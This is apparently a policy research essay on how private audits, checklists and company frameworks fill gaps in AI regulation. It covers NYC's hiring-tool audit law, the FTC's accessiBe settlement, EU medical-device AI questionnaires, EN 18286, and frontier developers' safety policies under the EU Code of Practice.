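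The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about other parts of the job market. It also included 124 employers that had no New York jobs listed at the time. Even among the 267 that did, only 5% had published an audit.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Local Law 144 does not punish a low impact ratio, but a plaintiff could use one as evidence in a federal discrimination case. The city's penalty for not publishing an audit is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal case could cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although the auditors said many tools on the market score lower than that.

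### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for civil rights, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that few individual ratios were low, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios. Many employers published unflattering results, so the audits were not simply a way to advertise fair tools.

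Auditors applied even the fixed formula differently. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The data caused more serious problems. If an employer has too little data of its own, the rules let an auditor use test data, which comes from outside the tool's real use. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the tool could look fair however it treated real applicants. Only 16% of the reports used test data, but those based on real applicants often pooled several employers' records, and readers could rarely tell how much came from the employer that published the report.

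In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 48 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.96. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 32% (48 of 150) and the ratio to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

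One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, although the law sets no passing score. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Critics who expect private assessors to compete on leniency would predict this, but clients may also have chosen not to publish failed audits.

### What happened when the state checked the city

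In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases, none of which has been proved. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

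Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published lists of employers with audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. DCWP therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not have found any that had ignored the law.

Complaints were also unlikely to reveal violations. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The small number of real complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

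DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells hiring audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

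DCWP accepted nearly all the audits after a superficial review, which comes close to deference in Edelman's sense. This is weaker evidence for Edelman's theory than a court opinion would be, because DCWP did not rule that the audits' methods satisfied the law and could still reject them.

Enforcement may already be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP under its commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing city laws.

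### Accessibility in 48 hours

Website accessibility is a closer parallel to the AI Act's missing standards. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires businesses that serve the public to give disabled people access, but no federal rule sets a technical standard for private companies' websites. Many businesses use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), written by an international web standards organisation. These require, for example, text descriptions of images, which software can read aloud to blind users.

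Rebuilding a website to follow WCAG can be expensive. Companies such as accessiBe offered a cheaper *overlay*, a plug-in that is supposed to correct a site's faults automatically without changing its underlying code. According to the law firm Fredrikson, accessiBe advertised that its product, accessWidget, let every business comply with both the ADA and WCAG "in 48 hours for only $490 per year".

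In January 2025 the FTC alleged that this was false or unsubstantiated. Its complaint said that in a number of cases accessWidget had failed to bring basic parts of websites into compliance with WCAG, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused accessiBe of presenting paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. National Law Review (2025) reported that, according to the FTC, accessiBe sometimes asked reviewers to leave out the word "sponsored". If that is true, even buyers who compared reviews carefully could have been misled, which weakens the argument that reputation will drive out bad compliance products.

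The company settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3-0 in April 2025. The order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG or keep it compliant. The company must also stop misrepresenting reviews as independent.

The payment equals one year of subscriptions for about 2,040 customers at the advertised price. The order restricts what accessiBe may claim but does not require it to make the widget work. It also does not protect customers, who remain responsible for their own websites. Fredrikson reports that scores of accessiBe customers have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites. A provider that buys a poor AI Act template would be in a similar position.

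The FTC could challenge the claims about WCAG by comparing the product with the published guidelines, without deciding what the ADA requires of a website. A vendor that promises compliance with EN 18286 makes a similarly testable claim. A promise of "appropriate" accuracy under Article 15 is much harder to disprove while no standard or official guidance defines that term.

### Who notices a bad product

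The FTC investigated after a complaint, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold, a disability rights practice. Faults in an accessibility overlay are relatively easy to notice, because a blind customer knows when a menu does not work and anyone can test the website. But an applicant rejected by a hiring tool usually sees only the rejection. She does not know how the tool treated other people or whether she met the employer's standards, so she has little reason to suspect a faulty audit.

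Insiders can expose problems that customers and applicants cannot see. Inc. reported that several customers of the compliance start-up Delve announced they were moving to rivals after a whistleblower made allegations against the company, which Delve disputes. These customers had apparently found no reason to leave in the reports they had bought.

The AI Act should make some violations easier to detect than they are in New York. Providers that consider their hiring tools exempt from the high-risk duties must register them, so EU authorities will have a list of companies that claimed the exemption, which New York lacks. But a provider that ignores the Act will not be on that list. Providers also do not have to publish their technical documentation, so students will not be able to repeat the Cornell exercise on it, and detection will depend more on the authorities.

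New York's record is a poor guide to how well EU authorities will do. DCWP is a single city agency enforcing a law that requires employers to publish a ratio, whereas EU authorities will enforce duties on how the tool performs and can demand its training and test data. The FTC's success also does not show that EU authorities could act against a template vendor, because the FTC relied on its power over deceptive advertising. EU law also prohibits advertising that misleads businesses, but under separate legislation that AI authorities may have no power to enforce.

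## Medical devices and the first AI standard: whether early readings last

A poor template does limited harm if firms drop it as soon as official text arrives. Medical devices are a good test of whether they do, because manufacturers have worked since 2021 under a new EU law with few harmonised standards, and consultants and notified bodies wrote their own documents to fill the gap.

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) began to apply on 26 May 2021, before the Commission had cited any standards under it. The Commission cited the first five that July, mostly on sterilisation. Manufacturers waited until 2022 for two standards that almost all of them use, EN ISO 13485 on quality management and EN ISO 14971 on risk management. The Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*, a guide from a German consultancy, reports that no harmonised standard under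 the MDR deals specifically with machine learning.

### What manufacturers used instead

Most manufacturers kept using their existing standards. Like the AI Act, the MDR refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A manufacturer could therefore follow the latest edition of a respected standard and argue that it represented the state of the art, even if the Commission had not cited it. Adam Leon Smith mentions this approach as one of several ways industries have coped when harmonisation fell behind.

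It worked well for quality management. EN ISO 13485 is the European version of an international standard from 2016. The version the Commission cited in 2022 has European annexes that map it to the MDR but keeps the international requirements, so a manufacturer that had followed the 2016 text had little to redo.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together experts from the member states, also published non-binding guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity and the clinical evaluation of software. MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)* (2025), a set of answers on applying the MDR and the AI Act together, states that only the EU Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law.

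Some guidance has stayed in use after the law it explained was replaced. MEDDEV 2.7/1, a 2016 guide to clinical evaluation, covers the directives that the MDR replaced, but the notified bodies' questionnaire on AI still cited it in six places in 2024.

Industry convention supplied some of the numbers. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe how manufacturers of the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, validate automated inspection on the production line. A common method gives the number of parts to test, *n*, if the system may not miss any defect in the test:

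*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Typical values for high-risk inspections are 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which require a sample of 299 parts. A system that missed one defect in 100 would have about a 5% chance of catching all 299. The MDR contains neither percentage, but manufacturers and auditors widely accept both. A figure for "appropriate" accuracy under the AI Act could become established in the same way. Anyone can see from the calculation how much risk the medical convention allows, whereas an 80% default in a dashboard usually comes with no such reasoning.

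Even so, Smith reported continuing delays in certification under the MDR, and many manufacturers, especially smaller ones, withdrew products or postponed new ones. Missing standards were only part of the problem, because the MDR also demanded more evidence and notified bodies were short of capacity. The link between missing standards and higher costs is clearer for radio equipment. Until the Commission cited cybersecurity standards for these products in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. Providers of biometric AI systems could soon be in the same position.

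In August 2022, the MDCG asked notified bodies to write common guidance for manufacturers preparing their applications. The German notified bodies already had a document on AI to build on, much of which began as a private checklist.

### A checklist meant for the interim

Johner and Molnar (2019) wrote *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* to make up for the lack of a harmonised standard. They expected official standards to take years and said a guideline was needed only until then. They made theirs free and worded each criterion so that a reviewer could mark it as met or not met.

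Christian Johner's institute advises manufacturers on getting devices approved. Christoph Molnar was a machine learning specialist at LMU Munich. Their five co-authors included a lawyer, two people from the AI company Merantix, and Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad of TÜV SÜD, a large notified body. Purde and Rad therefore helped write the private checklist, and their employer would later judge manufacturers' answers to it.

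In November 2020, IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies, released the first public version of its own AI questionnaire. The questionnaire had reached version 5.1 by the time Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, joined the project. Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) replaced the German document in November 2024. It has about 190 questions and 33 authors, including Purde and Rad.

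The Johner Institute says that both questionnaires are based on its guideline, and the texts support this. For example, all eight of the guideline's criteria on labelling data reappear in the 2024 joint questionnaire as eight questions in the same order. The questionnaire's introduction also calls the document "the guideline", in a sentence that closely follows the 2019 wording. However, the institute has a commercial reason to make the claim, and the joint questionnaire does not name Johner or Molnar or list the guideline among its references.

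| Subject | Guideline, 2019 | Questionnaire, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | List every role directly or indirectly concerned with AI | Same request, with references to the MDR and four standards |
| People who label data | Monitor whether they remain fit and willing to do the work | Same request, with no reference to any law or standard |
| Users | Check whether they blindly trust or mistrust the results | Check whether they blindly trust the product or check its results |
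| Performance | Consider accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity; use balanced accuracy if some classes are rare | Same measures, but no instruction on when to use balanced accuracy |
| Explaining a prediction | Consider how far the inputs would have to change to alter it; not suitable for every method | Same request, "for tabular data in particular", without the general caution |
| Several records of one patient | Keep them in the same part of the data | No direct question |

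The last row concerns repeated patients. As discussed earlier, they may lead melanoma software to learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease. The 2024 questionnaire asks about the risks of splitting the data and about "label leakage", a broader term for clues that give away the answer. A specialist would probably think of repeated patients when answering those questions, but a small manufacturer working through the list might not.

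The 2019 guideline required balanced accuracy for uneven data, and the 2024 text mentions it as an option, alongside ordinary accuracy. This change matters for a similar reason. Balanced accuracy averages the scores for each class, so a program that always outputs "no melanoma" gets 50%, however rare melanoma is.

### How the notified bodies changed it

The biggest change was to the format. The 2019 guideline paired many of its criteria with practical comments, such as a suggestion to slip in records with known labels to check whether labellers were still paying attention. The 2024 questionnaire mostly replaces these comments with references to laws and standards. As a result, a criterion that seven people considered sensible in 2019 can look like a legal requirement in the questionnaire.

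Some of those references are weak. The question about listing AI roles cites a passage of the MDR on why a product qualifies as a medical device, which has nothing to do with staff. The references to EN ISO 13485 on competence fit much better. Five of the eight labelling questions and six of the 11 questions on evaluating a model cite no law or standard. Team-NB and IG-NB describe the questions as best practice in their authors' view and do not claim that they are mandatory.

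The notified bodies also added a section with eight questions about security, including attacks that corrupt training data or trick a model into a wrong answer. Other new questions cover what happens if a patient withdraws consent to the use of their data, and how the manufacturer will withdraw the product from use. The guideline already called for manufacturers to consider self-fulfilling prophecies when setting thresholds for monitoring. The notified bodies expanded this into a question about predictions that change the outcome they predict, and suggested comparing the results with an unaffected control group.

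Three ethical and legal criteria disappeared. Manufacturers no longer have to consider "socially unacceptable" outputs as such, list ethical problems in the instructions for use, or check that patients are not subject to purely automated decisions. The questionnaire still covers discrimination through several questions on bias and unrepresentative data, but now mainly as a risk to safety and performance.

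The notified bodies took a stricter line than the privately written guideline on AI that keeps learning after sale. Johner and Molnar had included criteria for such systems, for instance that the manufacturer should consider a way of resetting them to a known state. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the German notified bodies held that this kind of AI was "in principle" not certifiable. By 2024 their joint position allowed an exception if the manufacturer ensured that the device operated safely within the limits of its original validation. The change may be partly one of wording, since "in principle" already leaves some room for exceptions.

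### Capture or learning

The questionnaire is legally optional, but a manufacturer whose device needs a certificate would be unwise to ignore questions its assessor is likely to ask. The Johner Institute calls the document a "must read" for this reason. A private checklist has thus gained much of the force of a requirement without a legislative vote, a standards body's public enquiry or a Commission review.

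The group of authors is also small. Küfner, Rad and colleagues (2023) compiled the German notified bodies' companion questionnaire, *Cybersecurity for Medical Devices*, with people from several notified bodies. At least three of their co-authors also worked on the joint AI questionnaire. OpenRegulatory, a site that offers compliance templates, hosts the cybersecurity questionnaire as one of them, so manufacturers get the assessors' questions as a form to fill in.

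There is little sign here of regulatory capture in the usual sense, meaning rules that serve the industry at the public's expense. Most of the criteria give manufacturers more work, and the notified bodies added to them. Johner and Molnar also published their criteria free of charge, under a licence that let others correct and build on the text. Critics could still point to the consultancy's gain, since the assessors adopted its reading of the law, which is good advertising for its services.

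The questionnaire's content looks more like the result of learning than of capture. A group with practical experience wrote down what careful developers do, and a larger group of assessors revised it over several versions. The process is harder to defend, because patients had no formal role in it and the questionnaire gives no reasons for keeping, dropping or changing questions. One question, on measuring performance separately for different features, appears twice in almost the same words, which suggests that nobody edited the merged text very closely.

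It is also uncertain whether the questions help, because no study compares devices that passed an assessment based on the questionnaire with devices that did not. The questionnaire sets no minimum score for any performance measure. Manufacturers are asked to derive their targets from the intended use and the state of the art, and notified bodies decide case by case whether a device is certifiable. Two notified bodies could therefore ask the same questions and disagree about whether 92% sensitivity is enough.

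Supporters of Edelman's theory should be careful with this case too. Judges in the US studies deferred to procedures that employers had designed for themselves. Here, assessors from a notified body helped with the writing from the start, and no published evidence shows whether they examine manufacturers' answers or merely accept them.

The early reading is still spreading through guides such as one for small firms from Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency, which uses the notified bodies' questions to help manufacturers satisfy both the MDR and the AI Act in a single assessment. But the 2024 questionnaire leaves out the AI Act's specific requirements, which Team-NB and IG-NB promised to cover in a "comprehensive revision". They expect considerable overlap, but a firm that relies only on the current questions could miss duties specific to the Act.

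Johner also took the work beyond Europe. The guideline went to an international group on AI for health in January 2020, and Johner was later an editor of *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2022), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Johner Institute says it contributed significantly to that work.

This shows that an interim document can last seven years, but not that it can stay in use once official text is published. The MDR still has no harmonised standard on machine learning, so manufacturers have had nothing official to switch to. Quality management under the AI Act is a better test because it now has an official standard.

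### ISO/IEC 42001 after EN 18286

Firms that wanted a certificate while they waited for the AI Act standards could get one for ISO/IEC 42001. Some had reason to hope it would become the official standard. In 2025, Zanon Diaz and colleagues still listed it among published standards "expected to be harmonised with the AI Act". In October 2026, the Commission cited EN 18286 instead.

The two standards overlap because both draw on the common text that ISO uses for management system standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is built on that text, and the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes many of its definitions from it, including those of audit, competence and nonconformity. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore be able to keep much of its system for controlling documents, training staff, auditing itself and reviewing the results. The draft also has an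 annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and it does not require a provider to run a separate management system.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 differ mainly in purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop or use AI, and lets them set objectives that suit their business. EN 18286 is for providers, and its draft defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, ISO's general quality standard, also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool could satisfy every employer that buys it and still be of poor quality if it didn't meet regulatory requirements.

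The standards also define risk differently. ISO's management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a lost contract or bad publicity. The EN 18286 draft defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. Suppose the provider of the hypothetical CV tool learns that the tool rejects half the qualified people in group B. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the provider to assess the tool's effects on people, but leaves it more freedom to weigh them against its own objectives than EN 18286 does, which includes protecting those people's rights in its definition of quality.

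Article 17 of the AI Act lists what a provider's quality management system must include. The table compares some of these items with the draft and shows roughly how much extra work a firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have to do.

| Item in Article 17 | Clause in the EN 18286 draft | Likely extra work for a certificate holder |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 | Identify the legal requirements for each AI system and plan how to meet them |
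| Technical specifications | 4.4.3 | Choose and document a method for each essential requirement |
| Data management | 8.5 | Check existing procedures against the Act |
| Risk management | 8.1 | Focus on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Write a plan that meets the Act's requirements |
| Serious incidents | 9.5 | Set up reporting to the authorities |
| Resources and accountability | 5.3 and 7.1 | Probably little |

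For a well-run firm, this looks like an extension of its existing system. A firm that bought the certificate mainly to show customers has more to do, because several of the additions depend on knowing the law and the risks of each product. No published study has measured the cost of moving from one standard to the other.

### What following EN 18286 proves

A standard can have a clause on a legal duty without covering all of it. The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements listed in Annex ZA, the table at the back of EN 18286 that links its clauses to the Act. For example, Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9, but Article 9 has its own standard, prEN 18228, which is unfinished. A provider that follows EN 18286 today therefore still has no cited standard for the risk management it must carry out.

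The original wording of the Act created a further difficulty. Article 40(1), as adopted in 2024, attached the presumption for high-risk systems to the essential requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter. Article 17 is in Section 3, which contains providers' obligations. The European Commission's request for standards also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading of Article 40(1), a provider could fully follow a cited standard on quality management and still gain no presumption that it complied with Article 17.

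This was probably an oversight. The Commission had asked for a standard on quality management, and citing it would have little point if following it had no legal effect. CEN-CENELEC promotes EN 18286 as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17. Even without a formal presumption, an authority would find it awkward to reject a system that followed a standard the Commission had reviewed and cited.

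### Room for private specifications

EN 18286 may also help keep private templates in use. The October 2025 draft gives providers four ways to meet each essential requirement: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, and "other technical specifications or solutions". Its example of the last option is a maker of AI fall detectors that uses its own method or one that an industry body recommends, based on an in-depth risk assessment.

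This follows from the Act, under which standards are voluntary. But it means the provider of the CV tool could put its old template, with the tests for overall accuracy and the selection ratio, into a quality management system that follows EN 18286. The standard would require the provider to document why the template was adequate. If the provider did this badly, it would have a sound management system with a poor test inside it, and customers who saw "EN 18286" in the sales material might not realise that the test was inadequate.

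The standards on data, accuracy and oversight should eventually narrow this choice. The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, seems to be among the furthest from completion. The Johner Institute lists it as a working draft, while the related robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, has reached the enquiry stage.

The medical questionnaire and the future official text may agree here, because they draw on the same source. The notified bodies cite ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a system classifies things, in several questions on model evaluation. The Johner Institute lists its second edition as a possible normative reference for the AI Act's accuracy standard, which would in effect make it part of that standard. If that happens, manufacturers that followed the questionnaire will have had useful practice. They will still need to choose their own thresholds, since the existing edition, according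 to the institute, lists suitable statistical methods and describes them only briefly.

### Too early to judge

The Commission cited EN 18286 less than two months ago. No provider has yet had to comply with Article 17 for a high-risk system, so no authority has had reason to accept or reject a quality management system built on the standard. Firms also have no immediate reason to give up their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which remain valid and may be required by some customers' contracts. If many firms still hold only the older certificate in early 2027, that will be weak evidence of which reading of the law has prevailed.

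EN 18286 was developed more openly than the medical questionnaire. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed from the beginning and pushed for stronger consumer protection. ANEC is describing its own work and does not say how many of its proposals the committee accepted. But consumers had a recognised way to take part in the drafting, and the Commission reviewed the result.

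The planned revision of the notified bodies' questionnaire will be a better test of whether early readings last than the number of certificates. AI in medical devices has to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028, and the standards on datasets and bias may be ready by then. Researchers could then repeat the comparison made here, starting with the eight labelling questions. If the new standard on datasets requires something different and notified bodies change their questions to match, the 2019 guideline will have been a stopgap, as intended. If they keep the old questions, the private reading will have persisted despite the official one. The standard may instead contain much the same eight points. Researchers would then need the committee's drafts and minutes, which the standards bodies do not publish, to find out whether the committee had copied the points or reached the same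 view independently.

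## General-purpose models: developers who specify their own safety duties

Developers of the most capable AI models decide how dangerous a model may be, test their own models against that limit, and can then release them without anyone's approval. Medical device manufacturers have less freedom, because notified bodies choose the questions they must answer, and a device that needs a certificate cannot go on sale until a notified body accepts the answers. Developers of the most capable models also have to comply already, unlike providers of high-risk systems.

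The developers' duties concern *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Neither Article 55 nor any harmonised standard specifies how much risk is too much, although the Commission can already enforce the duties.

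### A code in place of a standard

Developers instead have the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out ten commitments on safety and security. The Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they described their chapter as "a way of complying" with the law, which leaves room for other ways.

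The European Commission has endorsed the Code, but following it gives no presumption of conformity, and Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. So a developer has to defend its tests if they are doubted by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Signing a code of practice still has advantages. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Developers that do not must show an adequate alternative means of compliance. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

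The Code may already influence companies that have not signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Companies that have not signed must comply with the Act, but not with the Code's chapters. If this one lawyer's reading is right, the AI Office is judging all developers against a voluntary document.

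### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

The developer first writes a "Safety and Security Framework". For each systemic risk, the framework defines tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and outlines the safeguards each tier requires. The developer then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead. The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a "Model Report".

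| Subject | Fixed by the Code | Chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | At least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation | Any further risks, and the scenarios for each |
| Risk tiers | Must be measurable and based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
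| Acceptable risk | Needs written criteria, a justification and a safety margin | The criteria and the size of the margin |
| Risk estimates | Must cover probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or words such as "moderate" |
| Safeguards | Must withstand attempts to get around them | Which safeguards to use |
| Security | Must protect at least against insiders and a team of about ten professional hackers with up to €1 million | Any further threats to protect against |
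| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | The evaluator |
| Reports | Due by the model's release, then normally every six months for the most capable models | How to argue that the risk is acceptable |
| Serious incidents | First report due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How to respond |

The Code lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, but it is precise about documents and deadlines. For example, a developer has five days to report that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. For each relevant test, it must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can check whether the scores make sense.

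A developer's choice of tier and safety margin can determine whether a model crosses a limit. In a hypothetical trial, novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Without AI, 2% succeed, and with the model's help, 8% do. The model has reached one developer's tier, which begins when a model triples the success rate, but not another's, which begins at a 10% success rate. Adding a safety margin of three percentage points would put the model over the second developer's limit, but a margin of one point would not. Both tiers are measurable, as the Code requires. The AI Office could still reject either developer's justification, but the Code contains no figure to compare the tiers with.

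CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that developers set their own level of acceptable risk but argues that defining tiers in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. This is only partly true, because a developer has until two weeks before a model goes on the market to confirm its framework, when it may already know the test results, and it can update the framework later. But it must record how and why it changed the text and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so it should not be able to change a tier unnoticed.

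### Two companies on biological weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic had safety policies before the Code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies worried, among other things, that a model might help people make biological weapons. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as rewritten in April 2025, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic has since revised several times.

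| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making such weapons |
| Higher threshold | Help for experts in developing highly dangerous new threats, or carrying out the work without humans | Substantial help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources |
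| Safeguards | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release; at the higher threshold, during development too | At least "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on the model, limits on access and security measures |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | In the 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |

The lower thresholds are similar, but neither contains a number. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's wording could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to Anthropic's "significant" help. Each company therefore needs a further document, such as a test with a pass mark, before anyone can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. In both cases, the people who decide whether it has also run the company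 that wants to release the model.

Anthropic changed both texts in 2025. On 31 March it added the threshold on state weapons programmes. On 14 May it amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the amendment as minor, but it made the standard easier to meet eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

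OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes this provision to growing competition. Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

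Anthropic made a larger change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The new policy drops the 2025 section on restricting a model's deployment and further scaling if safeguards fell short, and begins with recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic separately lists the measures it will take whatever its competitors do. These include a firm commitment to keep at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds. For other goals, Anthropic has a public "roadmap" of what it intends to achieve. Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than five months, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July.

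In May 2026 OpenAI instead added a document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI thus presents its existing policy as a way to comply with later laws, much as a vendor maps an existing control library to the AI Act.

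### Why developers might have to go first

Developers were well placed to write the first thresholds, because in 2023 few people outside the companies had tested the most capable models thoroughly. They know what a new model can do months before regulators do, and they keep learning which tests are misleading. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about how to tell whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. A threshold that officials set in 2025 could easily have been wrong by 2026, and a law takes longer to change than a company policy.

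A company can also apply its own threshold when doing so is inconvenient. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the two levels in its framework. Earlier models had reached only the lower level. The higher level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But this is one self-reported case, and outsiders cannot easily check the cases in which a developer concluded that a model was below the threshold.

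Hadfield and Clark's argument about steam boilers gives some support to this arrangement, because almost everybody agrees on the goal of preventing chatbots from helping people make biological weapons. People disagree more about how much risk to accept for the benefits of a better model, and developers decide that too. Clark's employer, Anthropic, also gains from being allowed to write its own rules.

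Smaller developers can start from a free framework with sample wording and blanks to fill in, published by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR based it mainly on the Code and partly on common elements of companies' existing policies, and warns that the framework may not fully meet the Code. It is useful to a company without a policy team, but it also spreads the large developers' approach to companies that had no part in designing it.

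### How company practice can become the yardstick

The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a company can move a limit it wrote itself. The Code restricts this in places. It requires security against insiders, defined to include senior managers and researchers, so a signatory cannot remove that duty by amending its own policy as Anthropic did in May 2025. The Code has no general exception for companies whose rivals are less careful, but it exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is freely available for download, presumably because a thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker model.

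The Code gives less protection against companies lowering their standards together, because the companies help define what counts as compliance. An "appropriate" measure can be one that follows "best practice", which Samwald and colleagues define as what developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. This goes further than legal endogeneity, because the drafters wrote the reference to common practice into the text.

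The Code also uses a stricter term, "state of the art", which means the forefront of research, governance and technology and goes beyond best practice. It requires at least this level for model evaluations and several other tasks. If a university team developed a better test of biological risk that no company used, the test could count as the state of the art but not yet as best practice. Which of the two terms the AI Office insists on will partly determine whether the companies' habits set the standard.

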